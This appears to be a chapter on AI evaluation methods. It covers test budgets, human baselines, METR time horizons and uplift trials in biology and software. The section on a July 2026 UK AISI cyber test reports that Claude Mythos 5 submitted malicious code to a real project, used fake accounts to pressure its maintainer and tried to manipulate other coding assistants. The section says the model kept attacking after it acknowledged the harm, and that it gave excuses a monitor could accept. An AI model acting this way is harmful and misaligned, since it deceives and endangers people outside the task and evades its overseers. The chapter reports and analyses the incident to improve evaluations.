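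A scaffold may help simply by making the model think for longer. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), researchers asked OpenAI's Codex to stop and report difficulties while it worked on puzzle games and mazes. Codex used more tokens with this instruction in every comparison. On the puzzle games, the four scaffolds they compared ranked in the same order by average score as by average cost. But the researchers caution that this doesn't prove that more spending causes better results, because an agent that reaches a later level has more of the game to play and so costs more to run.

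On six of the nine benchmarks in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate. An evaluator who wants to find the upper limit of a model's capability therefore has to check whether the model failed or ran out of budget, as METR does after each set of runs. Agents can also stop before using their full budget, so *Thinking Before Thinking* recommends reporting the share they actually used.

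A test's time limit also affects which unexpected behaviour it can reveal. An agent may turn to forbidden methods only after the obvious ones have failed, and a test that stops after ten minutes could miss this. This is a reason to give some runs far more time than the task should need, even if the extra time hardly changes the score.

### The UK AISI incident of July 2026

Later that summer, some of the AI agents in a routine test of hacking skill acted against real people and organisations outside the test, which its designers had not anticipated. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, on 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

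UK AISI ran a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. It had deliberately given the models internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, which the company offers only to selected organisations, took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. Across all the models it was testing, UK AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

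In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants into helping. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no resulting harm.

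Two features of the test probably made this more likely. AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and it believes this pushed the models towards more creative and transgressive methods. It also hadn't told the models to avoid social engineering (deceiving people to gain access). In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, AISI said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

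The score alone would not have revealed the incident. If the scorer checks only for the flag, a model that gives up after an hour and one that spends the hour deceiving a stranger both fail. AISI discovered the incident because its security staff were monitoring the network.

### What the replays ruled out

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" and as part of the exercise. This suggests an innocent explanation, that the model attacked because it mistook real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

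When a transcript gets too long for the model to handle, the agent software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers used this feature to produce a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then added up to 16 pieces of information. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator made up the results of its commands, so that it couldn't reach anything real. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and about what the test allowed.

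With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But its behaviour didn't change, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 merely lacked information, because it could draw the right conclusion when asked but didn't act on it while working on the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model was engaged in motivated reasoning, favouring whatever conclusion would let it carry on. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 types of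 clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite view.

The experiment has limits. The replays began when the attack was already under way, so they are better evidence about whether the model would stop than about why it started. The added information was in the model's own summary, but evaluators normally put rules in the instructions, where a model may pay more attention to them. The maintainer in the replays really was simulated, and a model might have detected this. The researchers left out their results for GPT-6 Astra because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation.

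Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they stated, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

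*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the model's conduct in the incident severe overreach and dishonesty.

### Reading the transcripts

A task-based test can reveal unexpected behaviour only if somebody examines the transcripts, which is slow. After the incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts from earlier evaluations for similar behaviour that it might have missed. According to iTnews, they contained nearly four million messages. At ten minutes per transcript, a person would need over 6,600 hours to read them all, or more than three years of full-time work.

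Evaluators use software to help select transcripts for people to read. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible cheating. Several people then review the flagged runs and agree on any changes to the scores. This works well for behaviour that METR has already defined, but a reviewer checking for cheating may miss unexpected behaviour of other kinds.

Anthropic's search for security incidents shows that a search can now cover a huge number of transcripts and still easily miss an incident. In July 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity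 incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic came across these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, in August while collecting material for METR.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the method, but there were only four, all from tests by the same outside partner, so the search might do less well on an incident that looked different. The search also looked for only one known kind of problem. Claude did not review the other 98% of transcripts, so it would have missed any behaviour that left no sign of internet access.

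What the model writes can also mislead reviewers. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models explicitly considered the possibility of real harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, so a search for guilty-sounding reasoning would miss many of the worst runs. When a model does discuss possible harm, it may give an invalid excuse that a monitor accepts. Anthropic concluded that, for this reason, one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident. Reviewers should therefore look at what the model did before reading its explanation.

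Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour even if the model correctly described its environment as simulated, because Mythos 5 gave the same description when its targets were real.

AISI has since written a test for the behaviour it came across in July and run eight recent models on it. The test consists of 100 simulated security challenges in which a model can attack somebody unrelated to the task.

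### When the test itself causes harm

A model can't hurt anyone by answering a benchmark question, but an agent with real tools can cause harm during a test. AISI deliberately gave its models internet access. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them. Those models had more excuse for treating real systems as part of the exercise, but that didn't make the systems' owners any better off.

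AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and it is adding real-time monitoring and more precise network controls. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that a test environment should prevent harm even if the model tries to cause it. This seems right, because the test is meant to find out how the model will behave, so its safety shouldn't depend on assuming that the model will behave well.

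Sealing off the environment makes the test less realistic, however. The designers have to replace the internet with a simulation, and if a model notices, it is harder to tell whether the model would do the same on the real internet. Adding explicit rules has a drawback too, because a model told to leave outsiders alone is being tested on whether it follows instructions. AISI's original test showed, by accident, what models did without that instruction. Evaluators probably need tests both with and without such rules, and they can safely run the tests without them only in an environment the model can't escape.

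## How can models be compared fairly with people?

If a model scores 60% on a new test, it may be doing badly, or it may be doing better than any person could. A human baseline lets a reader tell which.

A human baseline can also expose broken test items. When several competent people fail the same question, the question itself may be faulty. A person who answered "$7.00" to the GSM8K problem about popsicles would have objected when the grader marked it wrong. A security expert who tried the hacking tasks in UK AISI's July 2026 test beforehand might have noticed that they had no apparent solution.

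The most useful part of a human baseline for finding unexpected behaviour is the set of questions that people find easy and the model gets wrong. An evaluator can read the model's answers to these questions, look for a pattern and then write a proper test for it, without having to guess the pattern beforehand.

### Mistakes that people would not make

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the mistakes of 153 people and 20 models on 960 questions about pictures, taken from ten benchmarks. In the main experiment, each question had two possible answers.

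Each model correctly answered 32 to 71 questions that most people got wrong, even when people knew the question beforehand and could look at the picture for as long as they liked. For the stronger models, most of these questions came from three benchmarks, including V\*, which tests fine detail in large images. People may have been unable to make out the details on the screen.

The models' mistakes were more scattered, and individual models missed as many as 353 questions. Yet of 518 questions that people answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven strongest models. The models evidently had different weaknesses, so an evaluator should repeat the comparison for each new model instead of relying on a list of the last model's mistakes.

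Two test-takers with similar scores will get some of the same questions wrong by chance. To allow for this, Kang and colleagues count the questions on which a model and the majority of people disagree, and divide by the number they would expect if the model's mistakes fell at random. Suppose people get 80 of 100 questions right and a model gets 70. With random mistakes, they should disagree on 38 questions: 24 that only the people get right and 14 that only the model gets right. If they actually disagree on 30, the ratio is about 0.79, which means the model and the people get more of the same questions wrong than expected by chance.

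The researchers calculated this ratio for people who saw each picture for only 80 milliseconds and for people who could take their time. Dual encoders, which process the picture and the text separately, made mistakes most like those of the people who had only a glimpse. Models that process both together made mistakes more like those of the people who looked at their own pace. The resemblance for dual encoders was about what their accuracy alone would predict, and the researchers don't conclude that any of the models see as people do. Still, the result fits a known weakness of dual encoders, which tend to lose information about how objects relate to each other. An evaluator who didn't know about this weakness could have got a hint of it from the comparison.

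The same approach works for agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, most of which each model had attempted several times. If the time a task takes people determined a model's chance of success, and the attempts were independent, a model should have passed or failed every attempt in about 60% of cases. The figure was 83%, so something other than length makes particular tasks reliably easy or hard for a model. A task that takes a person five minutes but that a model fails every time is a good place to look for a failure that nobody has described.

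### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A fluent French speaker may do badly on a listening test in a noisy room. Evaluators observe only performance but usually want to infer competence, which for a model is the same as capability. A model that refuses a task, for example, performs poorly on it, but the refusal is weak evidence about whether the model can do the task.

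A comparison is misleading when the conditions hold back one side more than the other. Developers may spend days refining a model's prompt, while people get one sentence of instructions. If a model has trained on thousands of similar questions, giving people a few practice questions would make the comparison fairer. Unequal access to tools can also skew the results, even when the tool is as simple as zooming in on a picture. People also need enough time and a reason to try. Kang and colleagues used attention checks, and in one part of their study they excluded a participant who had clicked through without answering seriously.

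Testing models and people under identical conditions isn't always possible or sensible. For example, showing a person a picture for 80 milliseconds has no meaningful equivalent for a model. The evaluator has to decide which differences would change the conclusion, remove those where possible and report the rest.

### How viewing time reverses the ranking

Kang and colleagues gave people the same questions under four conditions, with these results in the online study:

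| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The picture for 80 milliseconds, then the question | 66.9% |
| The question, then the picture for 80 milliseconds | 68.7% |
| The picture for as long as they liked, then the question | 75.8% |
| The question, then the picture for as long as they liked | 81.0% |

A model that scored 75% would be 8 points ahead of people in the first condition and 6 points behind those in the last. Of the 20 models, 13 outscored people who had only a glimpse, but only six outscored people who read the question first and took their time. Seven of those 13 therefore went from above human level to below it, although their answers hadn't changed.

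Kang and colleagues recommend the last condition as the standard because it best matches how evaluators test these models. It still doesn't show how well people can do. On V\*, people scored 60.6% in this condition, while the benchmark's published human score is 98.95%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the published one covers the whole benchmark in its original format. But participants in the new study couldn't zoom in, and missing details they couldn't see is poor evidence about their competence.

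### Whom did METR time, and how?

METR's time horizon depends on human baselines more than most scores do, because its unit is human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, used more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours.

For the longer tasks, METR used professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who averaged about five years of relevant experience. On most of these tasks, they worked in the same environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. It paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other participants. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks, which take seconds.

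These people were skilled but new to the code. In a separate experiment on problems from METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A problem that a maintainer fixes in ten minutes could therefore count as a task of 50 minutes to three hours. Agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted and were worse than what the maintainers' times predicted, so a model with a one-hour horizon is better compared with a capable newcomer than with someone who knows the project.

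METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the successful human times:

*t* = (*t*₁ × *t*₂ × … × *t*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If three people finish a task in one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean of their times is about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is about 3.7. The geometric mean is less affected by one very slow person, which is useful when a task typically has only about four attempts.

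Leaving out people's failed attempts is harder to defend. METR counts a model's failures against it, but people's failures don't affect the recorded length of a task. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. If two people finished a task in three hours and two others gave up after eight, METR would record its length as three hours.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with human success rates instead of a fixed 50%. METR has generally played down its data on human success rates because participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. The result is very sensitive to incentives. According to a comment on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, if well-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of only 35.9 minutes on this measure, far below human level. The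 same change would delay the estimated date at which models reach human level only from early to late 2026, because models were improving so quickly.

METR has no usable human times for some tasks, either because it never measured them or because nobody succeeded. A researcher estimated the length of these tasks instead, sometimes with an expert's help. Such estimates covered 21 of the 169 tasks in the original paper and, according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks in the later collection. They are most common among the long tasks that matter most for the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* more than doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more, to 31, but only five of these had measured human times, down from six.

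### How much do errors in the human times matter?

METR estimates that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. If a researcher estimates that a task takes 16 hours, its true length could easily be anywhere from 4 to 64 hours.

These errors probably don't cancel out. When measurements are noisy, the highest ones tend to be too high, so METR expects it has overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks. One correction for this lowers the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

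Counting failed human attempts, by contrast, raised horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026, because a person giving up after eight hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

The doubling time is more stable (it moved by less than 10%) because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor doesn't change it. If every human time should be 40% longer, a model with a one-hour horizon actually has a horizon of 1.4 hours, and a later model with a two-hour horizon has one of 2.8 hours. The horizon still doubles over the same period.

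If errors in the human completion times grow or shrink with task length, they would change the trend in AI time horizons. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have used stronger people for harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check. If METR did use stronger people, its times for long tasks are too short compared with its times for easy ones, and horizons have been growing faster than METR reports.

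Even perfectly accurate human times would not show how hard a task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold increase. Human time predicts difficulty well across METR's software tasks as a whole, but it worked poorly when METR tried the same approach on video understanding.

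### Which people should a model be compared with?

Which people to compare a model with depends on the decision the evaluator must make. A company considering a model for customer support should compare it with its current support staff, while a government worried about biological weapons will care more about how it compares with specialists. A phrase like "above the human average" means little unless the reader knows which people took part.

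Comparisons with experts often rely on very few people. OpenAI compared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts, which is roughly the score of the third-best person in the group. Replacing two or three participants could change that figure considerably. It is even harder to show that a model is better than the best people, because the top score in a small group depends on who took part and who was lucky that day. Publishing every participant's score would help readers see how many people the model beat.

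Groups can also do much better than their members. If five people each have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. A model that scores 90% would beat the average person but lose to the group. In practice, people tend to find the same questions hard, so the gain would be smaller. A team is often the more realistic comparison for long projects, because few people work on them alone, but METR's times are for individuals.

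### When nobody can do the task in reasonable time

Human baselines become very expensive as tasks get longer. Four attempts at each of 50 tasks that take a working week would use 8,000 hours of skilled labour, or about four years of full-time work, and some of the attempts would fail. An unsolved research problem may have no successful human attempt to time.

Evaluators can instead estimate how long a task would take people, as METR does, but they should check their estimates on tasks that people can finish. METR measured the error in its estimates by comparing them with the times people later took. That measurement may not apply to much longer tasks, whose times are probably harder to estimate. This problem grows as METR adds longer tasks.

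Evaluators can also divide a long task into parts and time people on each one. This is cheaper, but it leaves out planning the project and fitting the parts together, where an agent might fail unexpectedly.

Another option is to have experts judge the finished work, because checking a result often takes much less time than producing it. METR's researchers did this when they scored the evaluations that models had designed. If people and models have both done the task, experts can score the work without knowing which of them produced it.

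Evaluators can also measure models without using human units. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model gives each AI model an ability score that can replace its time horizon on a plot. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's estimates. Evaluators can use such scores to compare models with each other, but not to tell whether any of them is better than a person.

### What should an evaluation report include?

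Many reports leave out information readers need to judge a human baseline. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks for questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and 28 of those didn't state how many people took part. One mentioned a time limit and one gave the screen resolution, although the experiment with the four viewing conditions shows that such details can change whether people or models do better. The researchers note that the original studies may still have been careful, since the audit could only assess what the reports described.

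McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, which they developed with advice from 23 experts. It asks developers to report:

- which dangerous capability the test concerns, and what result would indicate it or rule it out
- how many items the test has, with an example, and how people or models graded the answers
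- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards, and how they tried to get its best performance
- the results, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs
- how people performed on the same test
- what they conclude about risk, what evidence would change that conclusion, and any notable disagreements about it

A developer that reports a human baseline should describe who the participants were, how it recruited and motivated them, what they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer some other point of comparison. A reader would want to know how long OpenAI's 12 experts had, what they could look up, and whether they had any reason to try hard.

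McCaslin and colleagues recognise that some details could help someone build a weapon. They suggest that developers leave these out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

STREAM covers only the quality of the report. A developer could run a poor baseline, with only three tired volunteers, and still meet the standard by describing it honestly, but readers would know how little weight to give it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none.

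## What do trials with human users show that model tests do not?

Most people use models to help them with their own work. Uplift studies compare people with and without a model to measure how much it helps them. This depends on what they ask, which answers they believe and whether they can act on them, as well as on the information the model can provide. A human baseline compares the model with people, so it does not measure this help.

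### How an uplift study works

The researchers first choose an outcome, such as whether a participant completes a task within eight weeks, and write down how they will analyse it. This stops them from measuring many outcomes and reporting only the one with a good result. They then randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which gets the model, or a control group, which usually gets only the internet. Random assignment tends to even out differences between the groups, whereas people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or enthusiastic than those who don't. If the gap between the groups' results is too large to be due to chance, the model is therefore the most likely cause.

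Researchers report the effect as a difference or as a ratio. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. On one task, growing cells in culture, 53 of the 77 people with AI succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of the 76 without it (55.3%). The difference is about 14 percentage points and the ratio is about 1.25. The standard error of the difference is

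√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p is the success rate in each group and n is its size. Here it comes to about 7.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −2 to +29 points. The data are therefore compatible with AI making novices slightly worse or helping them a great deal. Because the interval includes zero, the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but it would be wrong to conclude that AI made no difference.

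### Two biology studies with different answers

Developers and governments worry that models could help people without training do dangerous biological work. Two studies published in February 2026 tested how much models help novices perform relevant tasks, and their results seem to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices answer questions and solve problems on a computer, while Hong and colleagues had novices work in a laboratory.

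| | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Outcome | Accuracy of answers | Completing three core laboratory tasks |
| Result with AI | Just over 17% | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Result without AI | About 5% | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Zhang and colleagues state that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), grow faster than the accuracy, p. An increase from 5% to 17% makes people about 3.4 times as accurate, which is still a large gain.

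The study was only partly randomised. Ten participants without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, each worked under one condition and typically did a single task. Fixed alternation leaves more room for bias than random assignment, though the gap is probably too large for such bias to explain fully.

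Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 0.49 and the novices using them scored 0.25. A developer who knew only the model's score would have overestimated what a novice could do with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with AI did better, scoring 0.28 against 0.21 for the best model. However, a few participants had found questions from this benchmark online, so the higher score may not mean that they used the models well.

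### Why do the biology results differ?

The choice of models doesn't explain much of the difference. Participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, although Opus 4 came out halfway through the computer-based study and few people used it. The laboratory trial ran the models with their safety classifiers off, which should have made them more helpful.

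The outcomes are a better explanation, because a novice can paste a model's answer into a form but has to do laboratory work by hand. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of its own trial, explains that participants had to work out for themselves which protocols to follow and which equipment they needed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

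Participants also may not have used the models as well as they could have. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

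The laboratory trial also had low statistical power, meaning it had a poor chance of detecting a real effect. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They calculated that about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting that gap. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only nine people completed them. Hong and colleagues estimate that, with so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

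Low power can't fully explain the disagreement, though. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so an effect as large as the computer-based study's 3.4 is unlikely on this outcome. A moderate benefit is still quite possible. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

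The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. That count overstates the strength of the evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons are far from independent. The result still suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, which the completion rates alone would not have shown.

### Developers who were slower than they thought

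The most surprising result from an uplift study so far concerns software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Every developer therefore worked under both conditions, which reduces the effect of differences between people.

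The researchers measured

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a positive value means that AI made the work slower. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact S was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%. In the raw averages the slowdown was even larger, at 34%, but the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' earlier forecasts, and the 19% figure allows for this.

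Screen recordings help explain what happened. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: the developers' overoptimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of unwritten knowledge about each project. They regard this part of the analysis as speculative.

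Testing the model on its own could easily have given a different impression. In preliminary work, Becker and colleagues found that agents could often write the core of a solution to tasks from some of these projects, but typically left out work such as documentation and important tests. An automatic scorer might not check for these omissions, which a developer would have to fix.

### What has METR found since?

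METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and soon had trouble finding people willing to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) conclude in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data are an unreliable guide to how much AI now helps.

The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept having to do some tasks without AI. Some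 developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task.

The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. A participant's account, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, describes withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI. If others did the same, the 19% slowdown applies only to tasks people were willing to do without AI. In its February progress report, METR (2026) nevertheless interprets the new data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially, unlike those of early 2025.

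METR also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). Respondents reported smaller gains in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because someone might use AI to quickly build a dashboard that doesn't matter much to the project. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew that developers in the first trial had overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample is also far from random.

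METR's newest design lets every participant use AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone does the same task, participants can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best. But the pilot measures only the gain from one model to the next, on a single task, so it can't show how much either model speeds people up compared with working without AI.

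### What can go wrong in a trial with people?

Even a well-run trial can underestimate uplift if people in the control group secretly use AI. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, and a quarter of the control group uses it anyway. The control group's success rate will then be 25%, and the measured gain will be 15 points instead of 20. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the laboratory's devices and network, but four of the 76 people in the control group later reported occasionally using AI for the study. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Becker and colleagues found three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings. Keeping control groups from using AI will become harder as it is built into search engines and office software.

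Motivation is harder to control. There is no placebo for a chatbot, so participants know which group they are in, and those without AI may be disappointed and try less hard. One developer in METR's second trial completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Most of the people who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues received an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist with a hard question. Someone who wanted to cause harm might try much harder, with or without AI.

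People also learn during a study, which can look like an effect of the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of whether a model helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Two other groups planned for one day only, one without the model and one with it. Comparing these two groups fairly tests whether the model helps people write a plan from scratch. But the first group's plans might have improved on the second day because people had more time to think. A group that revised its plans without the model would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra day.

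Finally, developers replace models faster than researchers can finish trials. Hong and colleagues collected their last data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. They also gave participants new models as they came out, including GPT-5 in the trial's final weeks. This is realistic, since people outside the trial could also switch, but it means the result can't be attributed to any one model. Using one version throughout would make the result easier to interpret, but that model may be obsolete by the time the result is published. Neither biology study is a good guide to how much the models of late 2026 help novices.

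### Clear answers or close observation?

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these problems. One side wants larger and stricter trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines, drawing on fields such as medicine, psychology and economics, for a type of study that the STREAM reporting standard does not cover. Among other things, it calls for researchers to specify their analysis in advance, fix the version of the model and check whether participants follow the rules. It argues mainly that governments and companies will base important decisions on the results, and that many published findings in other fields did not hold up when researchers repeated the studies.

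The guidelines also set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. This reduces false alarms, but researchers would need about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect in a standard two-sided test. Hong and colleagues found a p-value of 0.059 for the cell culture task, and 0.025 when they counted only people who had attended nearly all the sessions. Only the second is below 0.05, and neither is close to 0.005.

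In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues similarly defined in advance who counts as a non-expert and what would count as material uplift. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers confirmed material uplift in one of the four weapon domains. Without a definition agreed beforehand, a developer could dismiss an unwelcome result as too small to matter.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. Three of the five people with AI completed a standard biology procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

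They conclude that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail what people do at each stage, and divide the work into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Researchers can then see where AI helps and where people get stuck.

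The argument about variation between people is weak, because random assignment is meant to deal with it and the usual remedy is to recruit more participants. The argument about resources is stronger, since a laboratory trial takes months and Hong and colleagues still had too little statistical power after recruiting 153 people. The two sides are also closer than they first appear, because under the guidelines, researchers should focus on the size of an effect and its uncertainty instead of just whether it is significant.

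Close observation is the better method for noticing an unforeseen kind of failure. While preparing their study, Romero-Severson and colleagues had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and audio. The researchers noticed that it frequently told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The problem seemed to go away when they switched to another model, o1. Nobody would have listed this error as an outcome beforehand, and a trial that recorded only success or failure would have missed it. But the observation doesn't show how often the error occurs, or how many people would have succeeded without it.

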